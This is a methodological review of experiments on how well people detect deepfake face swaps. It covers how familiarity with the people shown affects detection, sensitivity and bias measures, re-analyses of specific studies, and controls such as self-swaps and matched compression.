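Viewers seem to routinely use what they know about a person when they can. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people ticked the cues they had used to judge videos of public figures. They reported combining what they saw, heard and knew in about 80% of judgements on deepfakes and 75% of those on genuine videos. Only 8 of the 390 judgements on genuine videos rested on visual cues alone. The tick-box list probably encouraged people to report more cues than they used, but a score from this kind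 of experiment clearly isn't a measure of eyesight.

### Whom the viewer knows

Since a face swap combines two people, there are four possible cases, and each gives the viewer different things to notice.

| The viewer knows | What can give the swap away, besides visible flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person | Nothing about identity | A clip of two strangers from the Deepfake Detection Challenge |
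| The inserted identity | A poor likeness, or a body and manner that aren't theirs | A scammer who appears on a video call as the victim's boss |
| The original performer | A familiar body, voice or gesture under the wrong face | A friend of someone filmed for *Welcome to Chechnya* |
| Both | Two recognisable people in one clip, or a remembered scene with the wrong face | Will Smith in *The Matrix* |

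Knowing only the original performer may help viewers spot the alteration less than expected. People mostly recognise others by their faces, and here the face is a stranger's. A friend may take the person for a stranger until they recognise a laugh or a way of sitting. For a film that hides its subjects, the worry is that a friend will recognise them. A detection score doesn't measure this, because the friend could notice the edit without working out who is underneath.

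By contrast, a viewer who knows only the person whose face was inserted sees the face they expect. To detect the alteration, they have to notice a weaker cue, such as the wrong build, despite the strong cue of a familiar face. Lewis and colleagues' unwarned viewers were in this position, which may help explain why they were no more suspicious of the Tom Cruise deepfake than of the genuine clips.

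Informed viewers appear to benefit from knowing the person. In *Subjective Evaluation of Media Consumer Vulnerability to Fake Audiovisual Content*, Khodabakhsh, Ramachandra and Busch (2019) had 30 people judge 48 real and fake videos from a public video-sharing site. Detection improved when viewers knew the person shown, and also when the researchers supplied a reference video that introduced the person and how they behave.

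The effect of the reference video is the more informative of the two. Viewers learn from a short introduction what someone looks like and how they move, but little about their career, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from noticing that the clip doesn't match the person's appearance or movement. But the test included six kinds of fake, from deepfakes to actors in prosthetic make-up, and viewers failed to detect two of them. Because the benefit is averaged over impersonators in make-up and computer-made faces, it doesn't show how much a reference video helps with face swaps.

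### Clips from Celeb-DF

Nas and de Kleijn ran the largest of the celebrity experiments discussed here. Their 130 participants were mostly female students, with an average age of 20. They took one genuine clip of each of the 59 celebrities in Celeb-DF and, where possible, two altered versions of each, for a total of 115 altered clips. Every participant watched all 174 clips in random order, without sound, and answered whether each was authentic or a deepfake and whether they were familiar with the celebrity.

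They were right 80% of the time. Since two thirds of the clips were altered, someone who answered "deepfake" every time would have scored 66%, so the figure is less impressive than it looks next to 50%. But these viewers were not simply answering "deepfake" a lot. They called 79% of the deepfakes and 18% of the genuine clips fake, which gives

d' = z(0.79) − z(0.18) = 0.81 + 0.92 = 1.72

with almost no leaning (c) towards either answer.

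The paper's table of answers gives different rates, 89% for deepfakes caught and 66% for genuine clips accepted, but its rows and columns appear to be transposed. With 130 people each judging 115 altered clips and 59 genuine ones, there must be 14,950 answers about altered clips and 7,670 about genuine ones. Those are the column totals, but the table labels the columns as the viewers' answers. Reading the columns as the true categories gives the 79% and 18% in the text.

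The error hardly changes d', which is 1.67 when calculated from the table as printed. But it shifts the bias from 0.05 to −0.41, which makes viewers who favoured neither answer look clearly inclined to call videos fake. Nas and de Kleijn also report a false-positive rate of 0.15 and a false-negative rate of 0.24, but they divided the right counts by the wrong totals.

Their main result on familiarity is that the odds of a correct answer were 124% higher when the viewer knew the celebrity. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this is a smaller gain than it sounds. If viewers were right about 75% of the time on people they didn't know, their odds were 3 to 1. Raising those by 124% gives 6.7 to 1, or 87% correct. The 12-point gain is still large for this field, and its statistical uncertainty is small. Groh and colleagues similarly found that people are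 better at detecting deepfakes of well-known political leaders than of unknown people.

Some of this gain could come from a change in bias, because Nas and de Kleijn modelled the share of correct answers without separate results for genuine and altered clips. If sensitivity were 1.72 for everyone, but viewers leaned towards "real" for strangers (c = 0.5) and towards "deepfake" for people they knew (c = −0.4), accuracy would be 73% for strangers and 82% for familiar people. The odds of a correct answer would then be about 70% higher for familiar people. Even this large shift in bias would produce much less than the 124% increase in odds, so familiarity probably did improve sensitivity.

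But viewers could have been more sensitive without seeing more flaws. Each participant saw the same celebrity in the same clothes and studio up to three times, with a different face each time. Anyone who noticed this knew that at most one of the videos could be genuine, and anyone familiar with the celebrity could tell which, however good the swaps were. The home videos in CharadesDF offered a similar clue, but they showed strangers, so viewers didn't know whose face belonged on the body.

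The familiarity question is also ambiguous. "The celebrity" in a face swap could be the person whose face appears or the person whose body does, and a viewer who recognised either might have answered yes. The answer may also depend on the quality of the edit. A poor swap that doesn't look like anyone in particular is hard to recognise, so some clips would count as showing unfamiliar people because the edit was bad.

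Familiarity might also explain why people who spent more time on social media did better on the task (r = 0.29). Nas and de Kleijn suggest that these people are more aware of deepfakes, but they probably also recognise more celebrities.

### "Is this Barack Obama?"

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* tested viewers without asking them whether a clip was fake. The 24 viewers, who weren't told that the study was about deepfakes, watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each, half of them genuine footage of the named person. After each clip, they answered whether the speaker was the person the researchers had introduced beforehand, such as Barack Obama, and whether they had seen the clip before. A "yes" to the first question counted as accepting the clip and a "no" as rejecting it.

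The clips fell into three groups. The first showed familiar people, including celebrities from Celeb-DF, Tom Cruise, Obama and Donald Trump. The second showed three people from Celeb-DF whom the researchers introduced in a short video at the start, only as Person 1, 2 and 3. The third showed unedited footage of real people who look like Cruise, Obama and Trump.

Viewers were more likely to accept a clip of a familiar person than one of a briefly introduced person, whether or not the clip was altered. They accepted 31.9% of the altered clips of familiar people, against 20.4% for briefly introduced people, and 90.4% of the genuine clips, against 71.8%. The researchers conclude that "familiarity thus offered no protection", but they base this only on the error rate for altered clips and leave out the lower error rate for genuine clips of familiar people.

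Treating "no" as the answer that catches a fake gives the usual measures:

| Person named | Fakes rejected (H) | Genuine clips rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 68.1% | 9.6% | 1.77 | 0.42 |
| Briefly introduced | 79.6% | 28.2% | 1.40 | −0.13 |
| Familiar, with look-alikes as the fakes | 92.3% | 1.8% | 3.52 | 0.34 |

Viewers separated altered from genuine clips better when they knew the person. They were also biased towards judging clips of familiar people genuine, and slightly biased towards judging clips of other people altered. Their d' of 1.77 for familiar people implies that they would have caught about 88% of the familiar fakes if they had called genuine clips altered as often as they did for Persons 1 to 3 (28% of the time).

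The researchers concede much of this later in the paper, noting that viewers shifted their criterion for unfamiliar faces and that overall accuracy was higher for familiar people (79.2% against 75.7%). They therefore describe the effect as a change in the direction of errors. Their original statement still matters in practice, since a scammer who impersonates someone the victim knows well may profit from the victim's readiness to accept the face as real. But the effect doesn't show that people are worse at detecting a swap on a face they know.

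The size of their advantage is uncertain. If every answer were independent, the gap of 0.37 in d' would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. But all the answers about briefly introduced people concern the same three faces, and three other faces might have given a different result.

The "no" answers also mean different things in the two groups. When viewers rejected 28% of the genuine clips of Persons 1 to 3, they can hardly have suspected an edit, because nobody had mentioned editing. More likely, they failed to match a new clip to a face they had seen once, which is hard even with unaltered footage. For Obama, a "no" more likely means that something looked wrong. But a viewer who noticed a strange blur around Obama's face and had no reason to think of deepfakes may well have answered "yes". The question measures whether a clip passes as a given person, which is what matters in an impersonation,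 and only indirectly whether the viewer noticed the edit.

Look-alike clips are unedited, so they help show whether viewers are noticing the wrong person or a flaw in the picture. Viewers rejected 92% of them. The headline figure of 26.68% of fakes accepted includes these clips, since the percentages imply that 7 of the 52 "manipulated" clips each person saw were look-alikes. Without them, viewers accepted 29.6% of the face swaps and rejected 13.3% of the genuine clips, which gives a d' of 1.65. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that participants did not reliably distinguish real from manipulated content.

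Viewers were right on only 23% of the "difficult" fakes of familiar people. The researchers had collected extra celebrity videos from YouTube and labelled a clip difficult if fewer viewers than average caught it. Because these clips were selected for low scores, we can learn little about familiarity from this result.

Deepfakes of famous people may also be better made. Software has far more footage of Obama to learn from than of most people, for example. The researchers acknowledge this problem but note that the Celeb-DF clips were all made with one method, which limits the problem for those clips but not for the extra videos, where the most famous people appeared.

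Memory of the footage probably had little effect. Viewers said they hadn't seen 97.4% of the clips before, and leaving out the rest did not change the results.

### Recordings of brain activity

The same researchers also recorded their viewers' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp, to find out whether the brain registers a fake that the viewer accepts. After they discarded noisy recordings, 20 people remained. Software sorted each second of the recording into one of four states: high engagement, low engagement, distraction or the onset of sleep. The researchers found no significant difference in these states between altered and genuine clips in any of the three groups. Eye-tracking also showed no difference in how long people fixated or how far their eyes jumped.

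They argue from this that viewers have no hidden signal to draw on, and that defences based on reading human perception "cannot succeed at any level of sensor quality". The data can't support that. The method averages over whole clips, so it can't detect a brief response, as the researchers acknowledge. They calculate that 20 people are enough to find a medium-sized effect, so the study could easily have missed a small one.

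The researchers treat the look-alike results as proof that the equipment works, because engagement differed between the look-alike group and the other two. But within the look-alike group, the recordings did not differ significantly between impostors and the real person, even though viewers told them apart almost perfectly. Since the measure missed a distinction that viewers made consciously and out loud, its failure to separate face swaps from genuine clips is very weak evidence that the brain cannot tell them apart.

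Tauscher, Castillo and colleagues (2021), in *EEG-based Analysis of the Impact of Familiarity*, looked for the brief responses that this kind of averaging hides. They used swaps of people whom their viewers had worked with for more than two years. They distinguished clips in which the viewer knew both people, one of them or neither but, unlike the table of four cases, did not separate knowing the inserted identity from knowing the performer. Five people repeatedly watched ten genuine clips and ten matching swaps, each five seconds long.

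The average signal dipped most strongly for swaps that mixed a known person with an unknown one, both about a tenth of a second after a clip began and again shortly afterwards. Researchers commonly associate the later dip, between 130 and 200 milliseconds, with seeing faces. A program trained on the recordings could also tell swaps from genuine clips when the viewer knew at least one of the two people.

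This fits the idea that people who know either the face or the body quickly notice when the two don't match. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only five viewers, and the mixed condition contained just two genuine clips and two swaps, which each viewer saw ten times. Anything distinctive about those four clips, such as the lighting or a sudden movement, could have produced the same result. Tauscher and colleagues also found that the program did better for viewers who were more familiar with the collection of clips, so some of the signal may come from remembering the footage.

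### Generated photographs of celebrities

Still pictures of celebrities give a similar result to the clips, but performance is much lower. Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT real photographs of 100 famous people, mostly film actors, and asked for a new picture of each person in a different pose with everything else unchanged. They adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the new pictures to match the originals, then cropped both to the head and neck.

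These pictures are wholly generated and have no original performer, so someone who knows the celebrity can only notice a poor likeness or a flaw in the image. But someone who remembers the real photograph can recognise it, and because the researchers found their photographs through Google Images, some viewers may have recognised them.

In one experiment, 115 people saw 100 pictures of celebrities one at a time, each with the celebrity's name, and answered whether each was a real photo or computer-generated. Then they rated how familiar they had been with that person's appearance, from 1 to 7. Overall they were at chance, with 52% correct and a d' of 0.10. In another experiment, 127 people did the same task with two other photographs of the celebrity, labelled as real, beside each picture. They got 58% correct, with a d' of 0.46.

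Kramer and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate accuracy at the lowest and highest familiarity ratings. Their estimates convert to the following rates, with approximate values for d' and c.

| Experiment | Familiarity | Generated pictures called generated (H) | Real photos called generated (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 1 | 34% | 41% | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| One picture | 7 | 29% | 21% | 0.25 | 0.68 |
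| With two real photos | 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| With two real photos | 7 | 57% | 31% | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Kramer and colleagues say that familiarity in the first of these experiments helped viewers judge real photos but hurt their judgment of generated ones. As with the Obama clips, the hit and false-alarm rates are easier to interpret together. The hit rate fell a little because viewers were more willing to call any picture of a well-known person real, but the false-alarm rate fell much more. Sensitivity rose by about 0.4 in both experiments.

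The researchers call this gain modest. Even someone who knew a celebrity's face extremely well had a d' of only 0.25 when shown a single picture. Nearly all the improvement was on the real photographs, which would also happen if people remembered some of them.

In a final experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures of a celebrity and had to say which one, if any, was generated. Half the sets contained a generated picture. Kramer and colleagues compare the results with a chance level of 25%, because there were four possible answers, but this makes people look worse than they were. Viewers answered "all real" on half of the sets that were all real. Someone who guessed "all real" that often, and spread their other guesses evenly over the three pictures, would name the generated one only 17% of the time. Viewers named it 33% of the time. Familiarity again helped somewhat, raising the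 model's estimates from 22% to 31% for finding the generated picture and from 44% to 55% for recognising a set with none.

Kramer and colleagues contrast their small gains with the larger gain that Nas and de Kleijn found for video, and suggest that video offers extra cues, such as sound. Sound can't be the reason, because the Celeb-DF clips were silent. The difference may come partly from movement, the second person involved in every face swap, and the repeated studio backgrounds, all of which a single generated portrait lacks.

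These figures may also understate the benefit of familiarity. An image generator was probably trained on more pictures of the most famous people and so produces more accurate pictures of them, and Kramer and colleagues noticed signs of this while making their pictures. If so, the generated pictures of the people viewers knew best would also have had the fewest visible flaws.

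## Unfamiliar faces and matched control clips

Viewers who have never seen the people in a clip can't use knowledge of an actor's films, a person's usual smile, or the original footage to spot an alteration. If they can still tell altered clips from unaltered ones, the clips must differ visibly. Strangers' faces are therefore better than celebrities' for testing how visible an edit is, though people are surprisingly bad at judging identity in unfamiliar faces.

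### How poorly people judge strangers' faces

*Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (Bruce, Henderson and colleagues, 1999) reports experiments in which people tried to match a face from high-quality video to an array of photographs. According to *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*, the array held ten faces, and all the images were full-face, well lit and taken on the same day. Viewers still got 30% of the trials wrong, whether or not the person was in the array. Letting them replay short clips as often as they needed helped only slightly.

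Bruce and colleagues also found that viewers relied mostly on the outer parts of the head, such as the hair. A face swap doesn't change those parts, so a viewer who doesn't know the original performer may well decide that a swapped clip and a picture of the performer show the same person.

In *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011), Jenkins, White and colleagues gave 20 British students 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities, and asked them to make one pile for each person without telling them how many people there were. The students made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5. They split photographs of one person into several piles but rarely put the two celebrities in the same pile. Twenty Dutch viewers who knew both faces then sorted the same photographs, and almost all of them made exactly two piles.

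Viewers who didn't know the faces had evidently mistaken changes in lighting, expression and camera for changes of person. Experiments by Megreya and Burton, which *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* reviews, suggest why. People who were good at matching strangers' faces were also good at matching them upside down (the correlations ran from 0.73 to 0.82), but they weren't especially good with faces they knew. Viewers seem to match strangers' faces by comparing the pictures themselves, since they have nothing else to go on.

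These findings have held up. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, put average accuracy at 60% to 90% on many tests that ask whether two images show the same person. Some people score near chance and a few are exceptionally good. Training courses improve accuracy by about 6% or not at all. *Face masks and fake masks* lists studies in which checkout assistants, passport officers and police officers also did poorly. People also make many errors with video. Sagana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and elusive*, had 229 people compare low-quality videos of staged crimes with a suspect's photograph. Those who saw the full face in both were right 74% of the time, with a sensitivity (d') of 1.09, even though they could pause and replay the videos.

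People who know the face do far better with the same material. In *Face recognition in poor-quality video*, Burton, Wilson and colleagues found that viewers who knew the targets personally identified them very well from security footage, while viewers who didn't did very poorly. *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces* reports the same gap and adds that familiarity changed how well viewers could tell people apart, not their bias towards one answer. A brief introduction did little to close the gap unless it encouraged viewers to engage with the face more deeply or socially. A minute of video therefore isn't enough to make a face familiar, and the three people whom viewers met briefly in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* were probably closer to strangers.

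A score at chance with strangers' faces means that viewers didn't see the flaws or didn't recognise them as signs of editing. It is weak evidence of whether friends of either person would be fooled, because friends can notice things that strangers can't, such as a poor likeness or a familiar way of sitting. It also doesn't show that the altered face looks like the inserted person, because viewers who have never seen that person can't tell a perfect copy from a face that resembles nobody.

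### Where to find strangers

Celebrity interviews are easy to collect, but researchers usually have to pay strangers to appear. According to Li and colleagues, the DeeperForensics collection has 100 paid actors and the Deepfake Detection Challenge has 960. Wöhler, Henningson and colleagues (2020) recorded the face-swap collection in *PEFS* specifically for perception experiments. Their performers read a text, reacted to emotional material and spoke freely. The researchers also marked some of the flaws that viewers reported.

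Even paid actors may be familiar to some participants. Sagana and colleagues asked participants whether they knew anyone in the videos or photographs and excluded 12 who said they did.

### Making altered and unaltered clips match

The best control for an altered clip is the recording it came from. The body, room, lighting and camera movement are the same in both, so the only difference is what the software changed. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) describes an early release of the contest's data that includes both the original videos and the face swaps, which allows this comparison.

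But that release also shows how a mismatch can arise. The main swapping program did badly when the face was close to the camera, so the makers swapped faces only in videos that scored below 0.25 on a measure of closeness, but allowed unaltered videos up to 0.3. Every video between 0.25 and 0.3 was therefore genuine, and a viewer or a program could have learned to label close-ups as genuine without examining the face. A researcher who uses such a collection should take only the unaltered videos that have an altered version.

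The two versions also need to match in length, resolution, frame rate, compression and sound. Shykula and colleagues trimmed and muted every clip so that viewers judged each one on the same amount and type of evidence.

Altered and unaltered clips can differ in compression, which is easy to overlook. Editing software usually decompresses the video, changes the face and compresses the result again, while the original stays as the camera recorded it. The researcher should decompress and recompress the unaltered clip the same number of times with the same settings, so that viewers can't use compression to tell the clips apart.

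The experiments by Josephs and colleagues give an idea of how much this could matter. Their viewers called 28% of ordinary genuine clips fake and 40% of heavily compressed genuine clips. Suppose a researcher has a perfect edit, which leaves no trace, but heavily compresses only the altered clips. If viewers respond as they did there,

d' = z(0.40) − z(0.28) = −0.25 + 0.58 = 0.33

If the altered clips are more compressed than the genuine ones and viewers notice only the compression, the researcher would wrongly report that they could detect the edit to some extent. If the genuine clips are the worse ones, viewers suspect them instead, and a visible edit may seem undetectable.

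Playing both versions with their sound is fair, but a mismatched voice can reveal the swap, so a researcher who wants to test only the picture should mute all the clips.

### One version per viewer

No viewer should see both versions of a recording, because seeing the same body with two different faces reveals the swap. This could have happened with the home videos in CharadesDF. If half the viewers see one version and half see the other, as in Köbis and colleagues' study, each recording still serves as its own control.

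The inserted faces can cause the same problem. The contest's makers trained a model on two people and then put each person's face into the other's videos, which is an efficient way to make swaps. A viewer who sees one of these swaps and a genuine clip of the inserted person sees the same face on two bodies. Viewers who don't know the person may miss this, because people are bad at matching unfamiliar faces, but it's safer if the people whose faces are inserted don't appear anywhere else in the session.

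### Choosing clips by a rule

If a tool makes 100 swaps and the researcher keeps the 20 that look best, a near-chance score describes only those 20, not how the tool usually performs. Choosing a varied set by eye is less misleading, but the result still depends on the chooser's taste. In *Deepfake detection* (2020), for example, the researchers hand-picked 60 deepfakes and 60 originals from the contest's videos. Shykula and colleagues instead drew clips at random from each collection, separately for real and fake ones, so another team could repeat the procedure and expect similar results.

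Random draws will include some failures, such as a swap that slides off the face when the person turns. Researchers studying what a careless user would post online should keep them all. If they are studying what a determined forger could achieve, they may drop the failures, but they should write the exclusion rule in advance and not base it on how convincing the swap looks.

*VideoForensicsHQ* (2020) applied a rule of this kind to its raw footage. A program marked 66 points on the face in every frame, and frames were discarded if its confidence in the points was too low or if the points jumped too far from one frame to the next. This filtering could happen before any fakes were made. When such a rule removes a recording, both its altered and unaltered versions should be removed so that the two sets of clips still match.

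### Swapping a person's own face back in

With matched clips, a d' above zero means viewers can see something the software did. It doesn't show whether they noticed traces of the processing, such as blur and blending edges, or a mismatch between the face and the body. The researcher can separate these by making a third version of each recording, with the performer's own face swapped back in.

Making a self-swap, in which the performer's own face is swapped back onto them, takes little extra work. DeepFaceLab already trains a decoder for the performer, so a self-swap uses that decoder, D-perf(E(x)), instead of the one for the inserted face, D-ins(E(x)). Alignment, colour correction and blending stay the same. With a tool that works from one photograph, the researcher supplies a photograph of the performer, preferably from another day. Rössler and colleagues did something similar for *FaceForensics*,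 the 2018 forerunner of *FaceForensics++*. They drove each person's face with that person's own expressions to get pairs of genuine and processed videos. *Rank-based No-reference Quality Assessment for Face Swapping* (2024) describes a dataset with more than 140,000 self-swapped images made with five methods.

Suppose viewers call 25% of the unaltered clips, 35% of the self-swaps and 50% of the ordinary swaps altered. Since d' is a difference between two z values, it splits neatly into parts:

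self-swap against unaltered: z(0.35) − z(0.25) = −0.39 + 0.67 = 0.29

ordinary swap against self-swap: z(0.50) − z(0.35) = 0 + 0.39 = 0.39

The total d' is 0.67, and slightly less than half of it comes from processing alone. If viewers called self-swaps altered no more often than unaltered clips, that would suggest they couldn't detect the processing, and better blending software might not make swaps much harder to detect.

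In a self-swap, the performer's own face already has the right shape and skin tone, so the software has less to correct and probably leaves fewer flaws than in an ordinary swap. The difference between ordinary swaps and self-swaps therefore includes these extra flaws as well as any sense that the face and body don't belong together. With strangers, it can't include a poor likeness, because viewers have nothing to compare the face with.

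When viewers know the person, real footage of a look-alike, as used in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, adds the opposite control because it shows the wrong identity without any processing. This control doesn't work with unfamiliar people, because viewers can't tell that the look-alike is the wrong person.

### People famous in one country only

Comparing celebrities with strangers doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the clips also differ in other ways, such as the lighting and the amount of footage used to train the software. Jenkins and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same pictures to British people who had never heard of the celebrities and to Dutch people who knew them.

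The British and Dutch viewers could still have differed in other ways, such as motivation. A researcher can control for such differences by adding people who are famous only in Britain and showing every clip to both groups. The figures below are invented d' values for such an experiment.

| | Clips of Dutch celebrities | Clips of British celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch viewers | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| British viewers | 0.9 | 1.2 |

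Familiar viewers do better by 0.6 on the Dutch clips and 0.4 on the British ones, an average benefit of 0.5. If the Dutch swaps were easier to spot, both groups would score higher on the Dutch clips, but the difference between them would stay the same. If Dutch viewers were better at the task, they would score higher on both sets of clips, which would increase the first difference and reduce the second by the same amount, so the average would stay at 0.5.

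This design still lets viewers remember footage they have seen on television. Filming the celebrities for the experiment would prevent that, but few researchers could afford it. Filming lecturers at two universities would be cheaper. The lecturers' own students know how they look and move but have never seen the new recordings, and students at the other university don't know the lecturers.

### Checking that the identity changed

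Viewers can miss an edit because it barely changed anything. *DiffSwap++* (2025), which presents a face-swapping tool of the same name, notes that an older tool, DiffSwap, often leaves the performer's face intact and makes only superficial changes. Ten volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well each tool carried over the inserted person's identity. DiffSwap scored 2.46, another tool called HifiFace scored 2.58, and DiffSwap++ scored 3.46.

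In the DF26 sessions, viewers caught only 42% of the HifiFace swaps, the lowest rate of the four swap methods compared earlier. HifiFace swaps may be hard to spot partly because they keep much of the performer's face. This is only a guess, since one study had 48 answers and the other had 10 volunteers and was promoting a rival tool. A detection experiment should be able to rule it out.

Nirkin, Masi and colleagues (2017), in *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception*, tested how face swapping affects identity, using a face-recognition program that classified pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people. Its accuracy was 98.1% on unaltered photographs and 97.1% when one of the two had the person's face replaced with their own face from another picture, so the processing alone hardly affected identity. When they placed each face on a randomly chosen stranger,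 the program matched the altered picture to other photographs of the inserted person with 86.4% accuracy. It also matched the altered picture to the original performer with 72.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, even though the swap had replaced the performer's inner face.

As Nirkin and colleagues improved the fit between face and head, the program scored the result as less like the inserted person and more like the performer. A cruder version of the method had scored 92.3% for the inserted person and 64.6% for the performer. A swap that nobody notices may therefore also change the apparent identity less.

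Programs and people don't always agree about likeness, however. In *PerFace*, Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people sets of three swapped pictures, all using the same performer's head, and asked which of two faces looked more like the third. ArcFace, a widely used recognition program, made the same choice as people 70.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After Kumagai and colleagues trained it on such judgements, the figure rose to 91.7%. They scored both versions only on sets where all the human judges agreed, which are presumably easier. They warn that people may still see the same person before and after a swap, even when a program reports two identities.

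It's therefore worth asking people directly whether an altered clip shows the same person as another recording of the performer. Strangers often say "different" about two genuine pictures of one person, as the British students did, so the researcher also needs pairs of unaltered recordings for comparison. If viewers say "same" for 80% of the unaltered pairs and 30% of the pairs with a swap, the swap has changed who the person appears to be. If the figures are 80% and 75%, it has hardly done so, and a low detection score would be unsurprising. The two recordings in each pair should come from different days, because viewers who rely on hair and clothes will otherwise say "same" whatever the software has done.

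### A case with unmatched controls

The user study in *VideoForensicsHQ* shows how much the choice of genuine clips can affect a result. The researchers wanted to compare their own fakes, which were meant to be free of visible flaws, with the NeuralTextures clips from *FaceForensics++*. They drew 39 clips at random and showed them in a different order to each of 61 viewers, mostly computer scientists who knew little about face manipulation. The viewers judged whether each clip looked real or fake.

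| Clips | Number | Called fake |
|---|---|---|
| VideoForensicsHQ fakes | 13 | 34.2% |
| NeuralTextures fakes | 13 | 85.7% |
| Unmodified clips from both collections | 13 | 15.0% |

Using the 15% as the false-alarm rate for both kinds of fake gives

VideoForensicsHQ: d' = z(0.342) − z(0.150) = −0.41 + 1.04 = 0.63

NeuralTextures: d' = z(0.857) − z(0.150) = 1.07 + 1.04 = 2.10

The new fakes were much harder to spot than the others, but viewers still called them fake more than twice as often as they called genuine clips fake. People could therefore detect them to some extent, although the paper describes them as ones that a human would not be able to spot.

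Both values of d' may be off, though, because the 15% combines six genuine clips from VideoForensicsHQ with seven from FaceForensics++. VideoForensicsHQ has mostly high-resolution video with large faces, while the older FaceForensics++ consists of YouTube clips of varying quality. If viewers called 10% of the genuine VideoForensicsHQ clips fake, the rate for the genuine FaceForensics++ clips must have been about 19%, and the two values of d' become 0.87 and 1.93. If they called 20% of the VideoForensicsHQ clips fake, the FaceForensics++ rate was about 11%, and the values become 0.43 and 2.31. The VideoForensicsHQ fakes are harder to spot in both cases, but their d' could vary by a factor of two depending on a breakdown that the paper doesn't give. With only six or seven genuine clips in each group, one odd-looking clip could move a rate by several points.

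Viewers explained their judgments by citing flaws inside the mouth and unnatural eye movements, which the researchers wanted to learn about. But some also complained that the speech was out of step with the lips, or that the spoken language didn't match text in the picture. The language mismatch is unrelated to how well the software drew the face, and it can also occur in a genuine clip. Muting the clips and using the original recordings as controls would have removed most of these problems.

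These edits also change a person's expression but keep their identity, so neither d' measures how well people detect face swaps. To make the new fakes, the researchers trained a model on 5,000 to 6,000 frames of one person and used it to redraw that person's face in other footage of them. This is closer to a self-swap than to a swap between two people, because the face, head and skin tone already match. An equally careful swap between two people would probably be easier to spot.

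### A small study in numbers

A researcher could combine most of these controls in a fairly small experiment, using actors from a collection whose members agreed to have their faces altered.

An experimenter can draw 48 actors at random as original performers and another 48 to lend their faces, then pair them at random within groups of the same sex and similar age and skin tone. Kumagai and colleagues note that swaps across age or sex tend to look unnatural, so unrestricted pairing would mostly test whether people notice bad pairings. Each clip is ten seconds from one recording of a performer, starting at a random point. If the software fails to find the face in more than 5% of the frames, the experimenter moves on to the next actor on the list before making any swaps.

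Each recording has an unaltered version, a self-swap and an ordinary swap, for 144 clips in total. All the clips have the same resolution, frame rate and compression, and none has sound.

**Viewers.** Recruit 80 people and divide them at random into four groups of 20. Divide the recordings into four sets of 12, and show the sets as follows:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
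| Group A | Swap | Unaltered | Self-swap | Unaltered |
| Group B | Unaltered | Swap | Unaltered | Self-swap |
| Group C | Self-swap | Unaltered | Swap | Unaltered |
| Group D | Unaltered | Self-swap | Unaltered | Swap |

Each person sees every performer once, in random order, and judges 24 unaltered clips, 12 self-swaps and 12 swaps, a total of eight minutes of footage. Across the experiment, 20 people judge each swap, 20 judge each self-swap and 40 judge each unaltered clip, which gives 960, 960 and 1,920 answers. The number of viewers and recordings needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to rule out.

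Researchers should tell viewers that software has redrawn the face in half the clips, including self-swaps, where the person is still the same. Otherwise, some viewers might notice the processing in a self-swap and still answer "unaltered" because the face seems to belong there. Viewers should answer on a six-point scale from "certainly unaltered" to "certainly altered", without being told whether they were right. Afterwards, researchers should ask viewers whether they recognised anyone and drop their answers about that person.

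An identity check would ask 40 other people, who have heard nothing about editing, whether the two clips in each of 48 pairs show the same person. One clip in each pair is a recording of the performer from another day. The other is the swap in half the pairs and the unaltered version in the rest. Viewers are split into two equal groups, and the pairs that include the swap for one group include the unaltered version for the other.

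The results should include the share of clips that viewers called altered for each version, and also for each of the 48 recordings, since a few obvious swaps can account for most of an average d'.

If the researcher also wants to know whether acquaintances would notice, they could film 24 lecturers from each of two universities and use 80 students from each as viewers. Each of the four sets would contain six lecturers from each university. Every student would judge 24 people they might know and 24 strangers, and the same lecturers would serve as familiar faces for one group of students and unfamiliar faces for the other.

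## When a score near chance shows there is nothing to see

Suppose the viewers in that experiment label 25% of the unaltered clips and 26% of the swaps as altered. The researcher can report finding no clear difference. Claiming that viewers can't see the edits takes more evidence, because an experiment that is too small could give the same result even if the edits were moderately visible.

Researchers often confuse failing to find an effect with showing that there is none. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a non-significant result, meaning one that luck alone could easily have produced. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing that there is no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study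 missed a real effect.

### What a small sample can't rule out

A viewer who gets 10 of 20 clips right scores 50%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 27% to 73%. For a viewer who favors neither answer, 73% corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of 1.2, about the same as that of the volunteers on Groh and colleagues' website. A viewer with a d' of 0.7, which is typical for ten-second clips of strangers, would get 10 or fewer of the 20 right about one time in seven.

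If 100 people judge the same 20 clips and get half of the 2,000 answers right, the interval shrinks to between 48% and 52%. We then know quite precisely how well people like these do on those 20 clips, but much less about how well they would do on another 20 clips from the same software.

### Choosing a margin

No experiment can show that d' is exactly zero, because every interval estimate has some width. An experiment can show that d' is smaller than an equivalence margin, a value the researcher considers too small to matter. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, say that researchers must choose the margin before they collect the data. Otherwise, they could pick a margin that fits the result.

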